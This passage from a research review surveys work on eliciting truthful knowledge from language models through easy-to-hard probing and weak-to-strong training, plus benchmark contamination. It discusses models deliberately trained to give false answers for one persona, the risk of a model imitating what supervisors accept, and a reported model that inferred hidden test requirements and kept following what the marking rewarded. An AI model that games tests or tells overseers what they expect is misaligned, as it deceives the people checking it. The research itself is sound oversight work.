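Mallen and colleagues created the missing conflict by training models to answer correctly for Alice and falsely for Bob. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets, which produced 96 models. Bob's false answers follow a consistent rule in each dataset. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. In others, he judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether its longitude is above zero, and whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never".

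A linear probe trained on Alice's easy questions could learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. These coincide in Alice's prompts but differ in Bob's, so testing the probe on Bob's hard questions shows which one it learned.

The best probing method recovered 75% of the gap, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling. When the researchers trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested on Bob's, the best method recovered 89%. Training only on easy questions therefore lowered the share recovered, but the probe could still often find the right answer inside a model that was giving a wrong one.

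Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A supervisor with only easy questions could not see this difference, because the output on those questions is true. Mallen and colleagues' rule was to take the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one. This mostly avoided the problem in these models, but they had Bob's correct answers to confirm it.

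They also tested unsupervised probes, which find a direction in the activations without using labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. A related method, usually called principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction along which the difference between their activations varies most. Mallen and colleagues call their version CRC. In principle, these methods have an advantage over easy-to-hard training because they can learn from the hard questions.

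Using the hard questions made the unsupervised probes worse, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true". CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the questions. The PCA method fell from 54% to 36%. However, the unsupervised probes rarely followed the model's false output. Those that did well on easy questions also tended to do well on Bob's hard ones, a pattern that was less reliable for supervised probes.

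A supervisor might also settle for knowing when to distrust the model. Mallen and colleagues recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of scores was for each new question. The best versions of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, even though the earlier data included neither kind.

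These models are easier to study than a real human simulator would be. They were fine-tuned on correct answers to Alice's hard questions, which no supervisor could provide if the questions were uncheckable. The fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly, and they had already learned many of the facts in pretraining. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead use a single mechanism that never tracks the truth but gives true answers whenever people can check. Such a model would have no truthful mode comparable to Alice's, and the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would work on it.

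### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which imitating the supervisor takes no skill. They ended every prompt with a sentence that stated whether the small model had labelled the answer correct or incorrect and asked the strong model for its own judgement. They then trained the strong model on the small model's labels. The average PGR was 0.002, against about 0.2 without the added sentence, so the strong model had lost almost all its advantage over its supervisor.

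A training method that rewards the strong model for confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor, also failed with the added sentence, although it had worked well without it. Its PGR was about 0.8 without the sentence and averaged 0.046 (± 0.108) with it.

Another of their experiments suggests that it matters how predictable the mistakes are, as well as how many there are. They trained small supervisors on only part of a model's internal features and gave the student all the features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. The student improved little on its supervisor. When they replaced those errors with an equal number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

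These are weak-to-strong experiments, so the training labels included the supervisor's mistakes, and copying the supervisor fitted the labels better than answering truthfully did. In an easy-to-hard split with a correct answer key, both would fit equally well. The near-zero PGR is therefore not evidence of how a model trained on easy questions would behave.

An easy-to-hard split could provide a simple test of whether a model learns to copy answers it is shown or to answer the questions itself. Splitting by a small model's mistakes suits this test well, because the small model's answer is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one. A researcher could put that answer in every prompt, train a strong model on the easy set with the correct answers as labels, and test it on the hard set. The strong model would score 0% if it had learned to copy, but about as well as a model trained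 and tested without the small model's answers if it had learned to answer the questions.

This would be a hard test because copying is the simpler rule and works perfectly throughout training. Real supervisors do not usually write their opinion into every question, so a model would have to infer it in order to agree with them. A pass would therefore be stronger evidence than a failure.

### Features that are more noticeable than truth

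The answer people would accept is only one of many things a model could track instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets make easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods look too good because they contain nothing more noticeable to the model than truth, usually have equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions with definite answers. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to test pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

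The basic easy-to-hard method was the linear probe trained on number comparisons. The unsupervised methods included CCS, PCA and a form of prompting in which the model labels examples in rounds, using its labels from one round as the solved examples in the next.

In one test of noticeable features, the 8-billion-parameter model had to identify the correct solution to GSM8K problems, given one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion, which reduced accuracy the most, is also the feature closest to an answer that people would accept.

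The methods failed more clearly on political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly every method's still did when it was about factual correctness, including those of the probe trained on number comparisons. On comments from news sites, when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, most methods' answers followed toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more.

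The table separates the basic easy-to-hard probe from the unsupervised methods. Ensembles and methods that combine both kinds of training are left for afterwards.

| Test | Probe trained on number comparisons | Unsupervised methods |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness of political statements | Followed political leaning more | Followed political leaning more |
| Sexual explicitness of comments | Followed toxicity about as much, or more | The same, except for repeated self-labelling |
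| Malicious commands, 70-billion-parameter model, training set at least 99% safe | AUROC 0.87 | AUROC at most 0.75 |
| Malicious commands, 8-billion-parameter model, training set at least 99% safe | AUROC 0.67 | AUROC at most 0.75 |
| Mathematics mixed with political opinions | Too confident about opinions | Too confident about opinions |

The malicious commands come from an earlier experiment in which an AI agent either did a computing task or used it as cover for downloading malware. In practice nearly all the available examples would be safe, so Canavan and colleagues trained unsupervised methods on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The easy-to-hard probe never uses these sets, so imbalance can't affect it or explain its poor result with the smaller model, where CCS reached 0.75 on a balanced set. With the larger model, the probe did better than every other method.

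The score of 0.87 may be slightly too high, because a method could separate some of the safe sequences from the malicious ones by style. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe had no labelled commands to learn this shortcut from, but its direction could still have picked up the difference by accident.

An imbalance between right and wrong training solutions didn't always hurt unsupervised methods. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, which surprised the researchers. Both methods did considerably worse when every solution was right.

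For questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low scores for incorrect ones, and scores in between for the opinions. They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence,

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

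where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on GSM8K and Var(X) is the variance over an equal mixture of GSM8K solutions and opinions. It is close to 1 when the opinions cluster in the middle, and 0.5 when the two groups have the same distribution of scores. If the groups have the same average and the opinions spread half as widely, it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method stayed below 0.6, though some ranked the GSM8K solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the averages were equal, a value below 0.6 would mean that the scores for opinions spread more than four-fifths as widely as those for mathematics. Some methods scored low for a different reason. CCS, for example, mostly separated the mathematics from the politics, which was an easy pattern to find because the subjects were so different. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic.

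### Combining several probes

Canavan and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble that combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some of them track truth. In the unsupervised version, each new probe counts positively if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. The second was to guide an unsupervised method with easy labels. They trained one probe on the CCS objective and the number comparisons together, and also built ensembles that give more weight to probes that do well on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

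The remedies helped in some cases, but no method did well on all three challenges. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that did not follow political leaning when the prompt asked about facts. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, however, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked the mathematics solutions less well.

The evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation is narrow. The training examples were number comparisons, which resemble neither political statements nor computer commands, and adding other easy datasets gave similar results in early trials on GSM8K. The researchers didn't fine-tune any model on easy examples. A probe trained on easy political facts might have separated truth from political leaning much better. The results still show that a probe can perform well on one hard task and track the wrong feature on another, without the supervisor being able to tell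 from the easy set.

### Answers the model may have read

Better datasets could add these conflicts, but every hard set needs an answer key, so somebody has answered every question in it. If the answers were available before the model was trained, they may be in its training data. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out for their own results, and they recommend test sets that are private or newer than the model's training data.

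*Benchleaking* is a recent name for the presence of test questions in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four pretrained models for it by giving them solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test questions this way, 35% of GPQA's, 7% of MMLU's and none from a 500-problem sample of MATH. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1% of GSM8K's and none of GPQA's.

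When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91% to 17%. The lower figure is too low, since the model could probably have solved some of those problems anyway. The counts may also miss questions the model has seen, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the whole question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test that hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models restored missing MMLU options far more often than they would by chance.

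Training data can still contain reworded versions of test questions after exact copies are removed. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded equivalents, meaning examples from which a model could learn to solve a test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The most effective standard filter removed only 6.5% of the equivalents. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one, so a small model's correct answers to easy questions may partly reflect equivalents it saw in training.

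Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, the collection of long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, but hardly at all on a similar test made of detective puzzles. When they mixed in reworded questions at the rate they had found in real training data, about four in 10,000 examples, accuracy on the half not used for training still rose by 10 to 11 points. They call this shallow generalisation because the improvement extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

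Most easy-to-hard splits would not detect the difference, since their easy and hard questions come from one dataset. Training on the easy questions may teach a model how that dataset's authors write questions, which would help only with hard questions by the same authors. Also scoring the model on hard questions from a related dataset would check for this. However, the evidence for shallow generalisation on MuSR is limited, because the detective puzzles may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. Olmo 3 scored 28% on them, when guessing would give 24%.

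### How wide a gap people can test

A private test set would rule out memorised answers, but somebody would still have to know the answers. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable labels, as with unsolved scientific questions. Researchers can widen the gap between easy and hard only by making the easy questions easier, because specialists must be able to answer the hard ones. Hase and colleagues did this with third-grade science, and Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise the strongest models.

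Making the easy questions easier widens the gap between the two sets, but the hard questions remain within human ability. A college physics problem may combine ideas that the model has seen explained many times at lower levels, whereas an unsolved problem may need an idea that nobody has written down. Questions with agreed answers are also unrepresentative, because specialists must have some way to settle them. They have no such method for many of the judgements that developers want from an advanced system, such as whether a research plan is promising.

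Extending the results upwards assumes, among other things, that models recover the same share of the gap over a given distance in difficulty, however hard the questions are. Researchers could test this with ten difficulty bins like those of Kordi and colleagues by training on bin 1 and testing on bin 4, then repeating this with bins 4 and 7, and with bins 7 and 10. The distance is always three bins, but both sets get harder. If the share recovered stays constant, there is some reason to expect the same just above the hardest bin. If it falls, a forecast based on distance alone would be too optimistic. Even a constant share would be weak evidence about questions far harder than any in the dataset.

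### When elicitation is enough

Hase and colleagues claim only that easy examples draw out what a model learned in pretraining, not that they teach it new skills. A test of elicitation doesn't measure whether a model can learn to solve harder problems than before. But elicitation is what a supervisor needs when the model already represents the answer, as the predictor in Christiano and colleagues' building example represents the tampering. If a model can already detect a security flaw in a long program, its developers have to get it to report the flaw, not teach it about security.

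This defence is sound as long as the knowledge in the test resembles the knowledge people will want from future systems. Burns and colleagues doubt that it does. A model's training data probably includes many science questions with their answers, from websites and textbooks, but it won't include a correct assessment of a plan that no person understands. The model would have to learn to assess such plans indirectly, perhaps through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues also suspect that prior exposure helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, results from prompting with a few examples, including most of Hase and colleagues', may be especially optimistic.

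Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that elicitation can still work. They took image models trained on unlabelled pictures and trained probes on their internal features, using labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The probe on the better image model reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels, a PGR of about 42%. The image model had therefore acquired useful knowledge without being shown any answers. However, this was weak-to-strong training, and the task was naming what is in a photograph, which people generally do well.

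Elicitation also needs a way to recognise when the model doesn't know the answer. A hard-set score of 90% is an average over questions with known answers, so a supervisor can't use it to determine whether the model can answer a particular uncheckable question. Canavan and colleagues' methods assigned high confidence to political opinions, which suggests that current methods are poor at detecting when a model doesn't know.

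### Questions written or settled after training

Altering familiar questions is an easy way to get questions a model hasn't read. MaxxBench is a set of programming tasks made by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. But a drop of 13 to 16 points is larger than the gap between floor and ceiling in several easy-to-hard experiments.

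The same paper reports behaviour that resembles giving the expected answer. On 9 of 63 tasks in another programming set, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated requirements that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on one task. The paper cites an earlier audit in which researchers changed a task to contradict such a requirement, and the model kept following the old one. It had apparently learned what the marking would reward, and on an unaltered test this looks the same as doing the task well.

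An easy-to-hard split could use old questions for its easy set and altered or newly written ones for its hard set. The ceiling model would also need new hard questions for training. New questions can still closely resemble old ones, as Spiesberger and colleagues' reworded equivalents do.

Questions that nobody could answer when the model was trained would make a better test. The model can't have read the answers, though it may have read arguments for and against them. Examples are a mathematical conjecture that someone later proves, with a computer checking the proof, or the result of an experiment that was still running. Bowkis and colleagues' proposal to use recently completed research problems is similar.

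Such questions could also supply cases where expert opinion conflicts with the truth, which ordinary hard sets lack. Researchers could ask specialists what they expect before the answer is known. Suppose they collect 200 yes-or-no questions and the majority of specialists turns out to be wrong on 60. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 70% overall but 0% on those 60. A model that works out the correct answers independently should score much higher on them, although with only 60 questions the margin of error is about 13 points either way when accuracy is near 50%.

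A low score on the 60 questions would not prove that the model was imitating people. Choosing questions that specialists got wrong also selects cases where the available evidence was misleading, which would often mislead an honest model too. Mathematical questions suit this test better than forecasts of events, because their answers follow from facts that were available all along. Even so, the test can include only questions that people settled soon enough for researchers to score.
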